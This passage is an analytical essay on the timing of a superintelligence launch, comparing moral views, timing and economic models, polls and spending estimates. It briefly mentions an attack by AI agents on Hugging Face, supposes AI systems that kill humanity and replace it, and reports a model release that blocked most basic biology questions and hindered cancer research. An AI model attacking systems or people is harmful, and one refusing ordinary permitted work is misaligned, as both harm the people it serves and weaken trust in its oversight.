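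Both moral views have consequences that are hard to accept. A policy large enough to change when AI arrives also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations entirely different people exist. On a strict person-affecting view, a policy that leaves the people of 2200 in misery does not wrong them as long as their lives are worth living, because they would not otherwise have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. On the impersonal view, at Bostrom's exchange rate, a thousand-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one in a million, even though some forty generations would live and die without the cures.

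### Binder's timing model

Nobody could safely wait ten million years, or even a thousand, because something else would probably destroy civilisation first. Bostrom's exchange rate accounts only for the time lost, but his 2026 paper cites a 2021 model by Binder that also accounts for this danger.

Binder supposes that every year humanity faces a chance $h$ of extinction from causes other than AI. A failed launch kills everyone, and a successful one ends all the other dangers. If the risk from AI starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate $r$, the chance that humanity comes through safely with a launch at time $t$ is

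$$W(t)=e^{-ht}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right).$$

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second. If $p$ is the current risk from AI, the two effects balance when $h(1-p)=rp$, so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{h}{h+r}.$$

This is the rule that earlier gave waits of 23 and 30 years with Ord's risk estimates.

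Suppose $h$ is 0.07% a year, roughly what remains of Ord's total of 1 in 6 per century after subtracting his estimate of 1 in 10 for AI. (Adding up his separate estimates gave 0.09%.) If safety improves by 10% a year, $r$ is 0.105 and the launch should wait until the risk is about 0.7%. If the risk starts at 20%, that takes 32 years. If $h$ is instead 0.5%, which implies a 39% chance of extinction over a century, the threshold rises to 4.5% and the wait drops to 14 years.

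| Safety progress per year | Counting only people now alive | Counting only humanity's survival, $h$ = 0.07% | The same, $h$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 112 years | none |
| 10% | 8 months | 32 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7.6 years | 4.8 years |

(All the waits start from a 20% risk. The second column uses Bostrom's basic model.)

The moral disagreement matters most when safety work is slow and the rest of the world is fairly safe. When safety work is fast, the two planners launch within a few years of each other. The contrast between 8 months and 32 years is also partly due to the high death rate in Bostrom's basic model. With the real rate of 0.75% a year, the planner who counts only people now alive should wait about 11 years, close to the 14 years the other planner should wait in a very dangerous world. People with opposite moral views could therefore agree on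 a date. Disagreement about pandemics could also put people decades apart even when they share a moral view.

Binder's model also limits how long a delay can be justified. With a 20% risk, an immediate launch has an 80% chance of success. If the risk of extinction before launch is 0.07% a year, humanity's chance of surviving until the launch falls to 80% after 319 years, so even perfect safety wouldn't justify a longer wait. At 0.5% a year, the limit is 45 years. If the yearly risk never goes away, extinction is eventually certain without a launch, so launching with any chance of success is better than never launching. The impersonal view can therefore support a long delay, but in this model it can't support relinquishment.

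### Would AI successors count?

These calculations assume that if AI destroys humanity, nothing of value remains. Barnett, who defends faster AI development for the sake of people now alive, thinks this is a mistake. Unlike an asteroid, AI systems that killed everyone could leave a civilisation behind. Barnett expects that they would build one of their own and perhaps spread across the galaxies. If their lives were worth living, the future would still have value. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement, a disaster for the eight billion people now alive but not an astronomical loss.

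Barnett infers that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated assumption that human successors are worth more than AI ones. Utilitarians can't just assume this, because they care about wellbeing regardless of who has it. They could argue that AIs would not be conscious, or would suffer terribly, but Barnett has found few advocates of delay who make such an argument in detail. Barnett also compares replacement by AI to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone dies and others take over.

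One critic replied that equal value is itself a strong claim, and that Barnett couldn't shift the burden of proof by calling doubters speciesist. Barnett answered that, given the uncertainty, an AI civilisation might instead be better than ours. Another critic said that people care about many things that AIs probably wouldn't. Barnett asked whose values that critic meant, because people disagree deeply. A third argued that so much uncertainty makes it prudent to wait. Barnett replied that delay might just as easily entrench human values that are worse than those of AIs.

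The third critic has a better case than Barnett allows. If people survive and later decide that AIs would make worthy successors, they can still create them, whereas nobody could undo an extinction. The AIs would also have killed eight billion people, which is some evidence about how they would treat others. The comparison with future human generations fails for a similar reason, because parents raise their children and are not usually killed by them.

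Binder's formula can show how much is at stake in this dispute. Suppose that a future run by AIs would be worth a fraction $a$ of a human one. The threshold then becomes

$$p^*=\frac{h}{(1-a)(h+r)}.$$

With $h$ at 0.07% and safety improving by 10% a year, the wait starting from a 20% risk falls from 32 years to 26 if the AI future is worth half as much as the human one, and to 10.5 years if it is worth nine tenths as much. The case for waiting disappears only if the AI future is worth more than 97% as much. Barnett's objection is therefore decisive only for someone who expects AIs that wiped out humanity to do almost as well as people would have, or better.

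Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over a billion years, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty. This is a good reason to ignore most claims about the far future, but extinction is an exception, because we can be sure that a species that dies out this century will have no descendants later.

If we leave out the astronomical numbers, the trade is only among people now alive. Barnett would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die in that decade. Cutting the risk by one point would save 82 million people now alive, in expectation. The earlier estimate for medicine suggested that each year of delay leads to between 3 and 16 million extra deaths, or between 30 and 160 million over a decade. So even the trade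 that Barnett rejects could be worthwhile, depending on how many deaths AI would prevent.

### Between the two views

Many people care about future generations without thinking they matter $10^{13}$ times as much as everyone alive. A planner can reflect this view by discounting the future. In Binder's model, a yearly discount rate has the same effect as extra background risk, because both make a later success worth less. If the planner discounts by 1% a year, the wait when starting from a 20% risk falls from 32 years to about 7. However, a person living 500 years from now would then count for less than a hundredth of a person today, and most utilitarians reject discounting for that reason.

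The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward*, which Riley Harris has summarised, that if existential risk is high and stays high, reducing it is important but not overwhelmingly so, even if future people count as much as present ones. A civilisation that faces a 1-in-6 risk every century can expect to last only about five more centuries, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains about six years of civilisation instead of ten million. If the risk in later centuries fell to 1 in 10,000, which is Ord's figure for natural hazards other than disease, the same cut would gain about 10,000 years.

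The vast numbers in *Astronomical Waste* therefore depend on the danger passing. Many people who worry about AI expect a well-behaved superintelligence to end that danger, so they can consistently ask for a long delay only if they expect the technology to arrive eventually.

People may also be unsure which moral view is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord suggest weighing each theory by how likely it is to be true and how much is at stake if it is. Applying this mechanically to AI would let the impersonal view decide almost everything, since even a 1% chance that $10^{23}$ future people matter outweighs eight billion living ones. Bostrom once proposed a different approach, an imaginary parliament where each theory is represented by delegates in proportion to its plausibility, and the delegates bargain.

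The delegates would have much to negotiate. The next table applies both standards to the same launch dates, assuming a 20% starting risk, safety that improves by 10% a year, and $h$ of 0.07%.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people now alive | Chance that humanity comes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1,120 years | 80% |
| 8 months | 18.6% | 1,121 years | 81% |
| 5 years | 12% | 1,094 years | 88% |
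| 10 years | 7% | 1,023 years | 92% |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 844 years | 96% |
| 32 years | 0.7% | 647 years | 97% |

A ten-year wait would bring nearly three quarters of the possible gain in humanity's chances, while people now alive would lose less than a tenth of their life expectancy. Waiting another 22 years would add less than five percentage points to humanity's chances and take away more than a third of the remaining life expectancy of people now alive. A compromise of five to ten years would therefore give both sides most of what they want. At the real death rate of 0.75% a year, a ten-year wait would raise life expectancy rather than lower it, from 1,120 years to about 1,218.

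These figures depend on all the guesses in the two models, including 1,400-year lives and steady safety progress. If safety improved by only 1% a year, the risk would fall from 20% to 18% in ten years, and a compromise would achieve very little.

### The young, the old and the ill

A planner who averages over everyone now alive also misses large differences between them. Suppose that 2% of seventy-year-olds die each year, and that the death rate doubles with every eight years of age, roughly as it does in rich countries. Bostrom's stopping rule then gives each age group a different best date, even if everyone thinks only of their own life expectancy.

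| Age today | Best wait from a 20% risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | none | 20% |
| 70 | 18 months | 17% |
| 50 | 10 years | 7% |
| 20 | 25 years | 1.4% |

A selfish twenty-year-old should want to wait nearly as long as a planner who cares only about humanity's survival. This weakens the idea that long delays sacrifice living people for the sake of imaginary future ones. On these assumptions, long delays mainly sacrifice the old and the ill for the sake of the young, and launching AI immediately does the reverse.

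Some would give the young more say because the old have already had many years of life. Bostrom objects with the example of a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who both have a disease that will kill them at thirty. There is one dose of medicine, which would let either of them live to fifty. It seems wrong to favour the ten-year-old just for having lived fewer years, since both would reach the same age with the medicine and the same age without it. But the example doesn't settle the case of AI, where an eighty-year-old has already had the long life that a twenty-year-old might lose.

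Bostrom also warns that people's interests may differ from the preferences they express, partly because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, hopes for delays in AI development even though her health gives her a reason to want it sooner. In The Atlantic's *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (June 2026), she writes that she learned at 20 that she carries a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. Pierson had her ovaries removed at 35, a few weeks before she published the essay. Amodei, who was once her mentor, has predicted that AI could cut cancer deaths by 95%.

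One of her reasons is that she doubts AI will cure cancer soon, because patient data are limited and trials take time. She also thinks researchers have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Her other reason is that AI will affect much more than medicine. She writes that she would cheer for more powerful systems if curing cancer were their only effect, but she thinks institutions aren't ready for the rest. She cites the release of Claude Fable 5, when Anthropic blocked most basic biology questions for fear of bioweapons, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker ones. Days later, the US government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely for a time.

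Because Pierson expects little medical benefit from hurrying AI development, her essay doesn't show that patients would give up a likely cure. A patient with months to live who believed Amodei's forecast might well disagree with her. She can accept the risk of cancer only for herself. Similarly, the death of Amodei's father from a disease that is now curable explains his sense of urgency but gives him no authority to accept risks for other people.

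### Who may take the gamble?

Launching superintelligence would expose everyone to a risk of death, including people who had refused that risk. A ban would also affect people without their consent, because some would die of diseases that AI might have cured. Barnett stresses that caution on this scale requires coercion, and prefers a presumption of liberty.

That presumption is convincing for a dying patient who wants to try an untested drug, since the patient bears the risk, but much less so for a company whose product might kill people on the other side of the world. Most legal systems also treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one, so a developer needs more justification than a cautious government does. But the difference narrows when a government actively stops people from building a cure.

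Häggström asks only for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, because requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. But young and healthy people could outvote the dying, and future people would have no say. Extra spending on clinical trials and existing treatments during a delay would reduce the unfairness to the old and ill.

In practice, a few governments and companies are likely to decide when to launch advanced AI, and Binder's model shows why that is dangerous. A government that fears nuclear war may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, it will launch once the risk from AI falls below 8.7%, while humanity's threshold is 0.7%. Suppose researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk from AI from 12% to 8%. The government launches at once instead of waiting about three years,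 so most of the benefit is an earlier launch rather than lower risk. Binder warns that sharing safety techniques could even raise the total risk in this way.

### How fast the public wants AI

Most Americans prefer a slower pace of AI development. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI without stopping it.

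The agents' attack on Hugging Face and the calls for a slowdown were in the news that month, but earlier polls gave similar results. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, found that nearly three quarters of adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns on the issue, but its result is in line with the other polls.

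Opinion on superintelligence itself is more divided. Just over half of voters oppose companies building it, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

Most of these polls didn't mention what people might lose by waiting. One that did, reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), found that 77% preferred slow, careful development even if breakthroughs came later, and 23% preferred speed even if it led to mistakes. But "breakthroughs" is vague, and respondents might answer differently if the question mentioned a cure for a parent's dementia. None of these polls asked Häggström's question about what risk of extinction people would accept for a much longer life.

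The evidence on age is mixed. In the survey that Axios describes, every generation gave similar answers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the September 2026 poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI development than people over 60. That fits the selfish calculation above, although young people may be thinking about their jobs.

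All of these polls were American, but the gamble would involve everyone. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans expected AI products to do more good than harm. Ipsos' Chinese samples lean towards urban, educated people, and people who expect AI products to be beneficial may not accept a risk of extinction. But if poorer countries have the most to gain from an early launch, as Bostrom argues, American opinion is a poor guide to what most of the world would choose.

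## What economic models say about trading growth against extinction

Pollsters rarely ask people what risk of extinction they would accept in return for higher incomes. Economists try to infer an answer from how people already trade money against much smaller risks of death. Similar equations can give very different answers. In one set of results, a planner accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies, while in another the planner refuses any risk above 0.28%.

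### How long to run a dangerous AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner acting for the whole population decides how many years, $T$, to run it before switching it off for good. If $g$ is the growth rate and $\delta$ the yearly risk, consumption rises from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$. (To keep the mathematics simple, Jones has all the growth and all the danger arrive at once.)

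An extra year of AI raises everyone's consumption by $g$ and risks everyone's life with probability $\delta$. The planner should therefore keep going until

$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta},$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators value preventing a death at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what an average American consumes. So $v$ starts at 6, and with 10% growth and a 1% risk the planner stops when it reaches 10.

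A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money. How fast this happens depends on a parameter called relative risk aversion, $\gamma$. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if $\gamma$ is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3.

| $\gamma$ | Consumption rises to | Years of running the AI | Chance that everyone dies |
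|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, $g/\delta$ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on for any $\gamma$ in the table. The same happens if the risk stays at 1% but the AI brings growth of only 5%, and weak links might keep growth below even that for decades. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up".

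Poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the yearly risk is 2%, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want to run the AI for about five years, at a total risk of death of 10%, while the average American would not want to run it at all.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

If $\gamma$ is 2 and we set today's American consumption at 1, a person's wellbeing each year is

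$$u(c)=7-\frac{1}{c}.$$

When $\gamma$ is 2, wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. When $\gamma$ is 3, it would make life only a twelfth better. But when $\gamma$ is 1, wellbeing is $6+\ln c$, which has no ceiling as consumption $c$ grows, so a planner can always justify more danger with enough extra wealth.

Jones uses this in his second model to study a single choice between launching AI now, with a one-time risk of extinction, and never launching it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

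| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate does far more to justify the gamble than infinite wealth. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births, and adds the death rate, which is 1% without AI and 0.5% with it. A planner therefore counts $1/0.02=50$ years of life without AI and $1/0.015\approx67$ with it. Even if nobody gets any richer, the extra years justify up to a 25% chance of losing everything. Extra years don't lose their value as extra possessions do. Jones (2025) remarks in a set of slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people do need more years to enjoy what they have.

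Caring more about the future can make the planner accept even more risk. If a lower discount rate brings the total down to 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, the same change in discounting cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. The 91%, like Bostrom's 97%, is so high because success would multiply the number of life-years.

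### What changes if the planner can wait

Jones acknowledges that delaying AI until it is safer may be better. Tom Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends the model by letting the planner pause first. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code for calculating the best length of pause had found a local optimum instead of the global one. New code showed that pausing was optimal in some cases.

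In Jones's second model, the option to wait greatly lowers the risk a planner should accept. Suppose $\gamma$ is 2, AI would halve the death rate, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. A planner who would only just accept a 29% risk in a now-or-never choice should instead wait about 17 years, until the risk is down to 5%.

We can also use the model to calculate by how many percentage points a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile.

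| $\gamma$ | AI brings 10% growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

(These figures assume that the risk is already low. At higher risks, a smaller reduction is enough.)

$\gamma$ matters much less for the decision to delay than for the now-or-never choice. With 10% growth and half the deaths, moving from the top row to the bottom roughly halves the required reduction. With growth alone, the required reduction falls to about a sixth of its top-row value, while the acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls to about an eighteenth. Economists who disagree about whether to accept a 20% risk could therefore agree on a year's delay. If the risk is 10% and a year of safety work lowers it to 9%, the delay is worthwhile in every row.

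### Why Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts so little risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with 30% under AI. They discount the future at 3% and prefer a $\gamma$ of 1.5. Their planner would launch AI only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would launch AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

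Differences in $\gamma$ and growth can't explain why Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts less risk than Jones's, which accepts 4.9% when $\gamma$ is 2. Growiec and Prettner assume a $\gamma$ below 2 and three times as much growth as Jones does, and both assumptions should make their planner accept more risk.

Most of the difference comes from the value placed on a year of life. To compare living with dying, an economist has to choose a level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Jones sets it so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, in line with what American regulators assume. Growiec and Prettner use a subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. They may have measured consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year. At that ratio, with a $\gamma$ of 1.5, a year of life is worth about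 430 years of consumption. For an average American, that is around $17 million per year of life, compared with the $250,000 regulators use.

Putting Jones's value of life into Growiec and Prettner's formula, and changing nothing else, gives very different answers.

| $\gamma$ | Value of a year of life in their results, in years of consumption | Highest risk accepted | Highest risk accepted if a year of life is worth 6 |
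|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

The 196 years would also fall to 63. So the 0.28% figure is a poor guide to what a cautious society should accept, unless people value their lives seventy times as highly as their behaviour suggests. These calculations also leave out any gain in lifespan. Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would make the gamble more attractive, but point out that AI might raise other risks instead of lowering them.

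They also calculate what people would pay to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. People would give up at least 10% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 1% risk of immediate extinction and a further 1% risk fifty years later. This result is less sensitive to the assumptions. With 30% growth and 3% discounting, the payment is 25%, and using Jones's value of life lowers it only to 20%.

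But the planner who would pay this has different preferences from the one who refuses a 0.28% risk. Growiec and Prettner use a $\gamma$ of 1 for the payments, because at higher values people would give up almost everything. That planner would also accept a 45% risk if the only alternative were to do without AI. The two choices are consistent, because someone who expects enormous riches will both gamble for them and pay a lot to protect them. But the 0.28% and the 10% should not be quoted as if they described the same preferences.

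### Can faster growth make people safer?

In all of these comparisons, doing without AI carries no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, include the background risk from technology that people already have. If $A$ is the level of technology, $\delta(A)$ the yearly risk at that level and $\dot A$ the speed of progress, the total risk over all time is

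$$X=\int\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

and humanity survives with probability $e^{-X}$. Dividing by the speed means that people who pass through a dangerous stage twice as fast face half the total risk from it. As in Binder's model, a catastrophe is eventually certain if they stop while the yearly risk is above zero.

This helps only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it might, because people will spend more on safety as they get richer. In their model, technology raises both potential consumption and danger, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up to reduce the danger. Poor societies give up nothing, so risk rises with technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the planner gives up more consumption and the risk starts to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

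If $\gamma$ is not above 1, the curve does not fall fast enough for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely, because people always want so much more consumption that they never spend enough on safety. A high $\gamma$ makes Jones's planner wary of AI, but it is also why Trammell and Aschenbrenner welcome growth.

The benefit can be small. In one of their examples, the yearly risk starts at 0.1% and rises at first, and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead would avoid about 1.1 percentage points of accumulated risk and raise the chance of survival by only 0.7 points. A rush that added much more than one percentage point to the risk of launching superintelligence would cancel this gain. A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above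 zero and could easily be high.

They say the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that all technology speeds up together, so the argument doesn't support speeding up AI while defences against it develop at their old pace. The second is that policy is sensible. If safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, perhaps because legislators respond slowly, faster progress can make catastrophe certain where there had been a real chance of survival.

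The argument can also fail for transition risk, which faster growth may increase. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to $\dot A^{\,\zeta}$, where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. If safety policy stays the same, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk by $2^{\zeta-1}$. The total risk therefore doubles if $\zeta$ is 2 but doesn't change if $\zeta$ is 1, as when each new technology carries a fixed risk of its own. Better safety policy can offset some of the added risk, especially when one measure covers several experiments, as waste water monitoring does for many biology laboratories.

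For superintelligence, $\zeta$ is probably above 1, because rushing leaves less time to test each system before building the next. If so, this model supports faster growth in general much more strongly than a faster launch of superintelligence.

Critics of an earlier draft raised two other problems. According to the *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad objected that the draft tied danger to consumption, when new technology seems a more likely cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since tied danger to technology and believe this meets his criticism. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the draft, pointed out that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous weapons however rich they are. The United States and the Soviet Union built most of their nuclear weapons during decades of rapidly rising incomes. The revised model doesn't address this problem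 because its planner has no enemies.

### Slow adoption when people can't undo the harm

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a different reason for caution in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). According to Jones's summary in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), they show that delaying a technology with large costs and benefits can be best if the costs are irreversible. Delay is worthwhile in their model because people learn more about the danger over time.

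Suppose a new technology would bring benefits worth 10 a year for twenty years, but there is a 20% chance that it is harmful and does permanent damage worth 200 instead. Adopting it now is worth $0.8\times200-0.2\times200=120$ on average. If a year's study would reveal whether it is harmful, waiting and adopting it only if it is safe is worth more, $0.8\times190=152$. But if people could notice the harm after a year of use and stop, having lost only 10, adopting it now would be worth 158, which is better than waiting for the study.

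Acemoglu and Lensman find that gradual adoption is best, and that faster improvement in the technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly if the damage from a mistake grows with the technology's power. They also find that firms adopt too quickly when other people bear part of the harm.

Their case for delay is therefore strongest for superintelligence and weaker for today's models, which people can usually withdraw.

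### How much to spend on safety

In a later paper, Jones considers how much people should spend to reduce the risk, assuming that AI is coming anyway. He starts with Covid, which had a death rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response, mostly through reduced economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of $85,000.

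How much to spend on reducing extinction risk depends on whether spending works. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% over the next ten years. No amount of money could remove more than half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. On these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That figure for spending counts only the interests of people now alive, and including one future generation raises it to 29.5%.

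Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that people spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown a lot since then, but probably not several thousandfold. It would be hard to spend $290 billion a year well, at least at first, because safety research needs experienced people and access to the best models. Jones's results are good evidence that the world spends too little, but weak evidence for any particular budget.

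In his comparison with Covid, he counts lost output as spending on safety, so the income people give up during an AI slowdown should count too. A slowdown that kept GDP 2% lower for ten years would fall well within his average budget, provided it reduced the risk as effectively as he assumes in his model.

### Guesses and omissions

Nobody has measured $\gamma$ for choices like these. Growiec and Prettner say that most estimates are above 1, but Raj Chetty, whom they cite, concluded from studies of working hours that it is below 2 and probably close to 1. The models' results change most in that range. The estimates also rely on ordinary changes in income, which reveal little about how people would value consuming 55 times as much.

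The $10 million value of a life has a similar problem, because it is estimated mostly from how people respond to small risks, such as the extra pay they want for slightly more dangerous jobs. Someone who would accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death might refuse any sum for a 1-in-3 risk. Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that dropping this assumption could lower the acceptable risk.

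The models in Jones and in Growiec and Prettner have one planner choosing for everyone, instead of rival companies and governments. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the leaders of these organisations are unusually willing to take risks. Jones wonders in his slides whether entrepreneurs aren't very risk averse. Someone with a $\gamma$ near 1 would accept a far bigger gamble than most of the people exposed to it.

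The simplest models also leave out outcomes between success and extinction. Jones's planner with a $\gamma$ of 2 accepts up to a 4.9% risk of extinction in return for 10% growth. If a failed launch instead left people alive but destroyed half the value that success would have brought, the planner would accept up to a 9.8% risk. If failure made lives as bad as success would have made them good, the limit would be about 2.4%.
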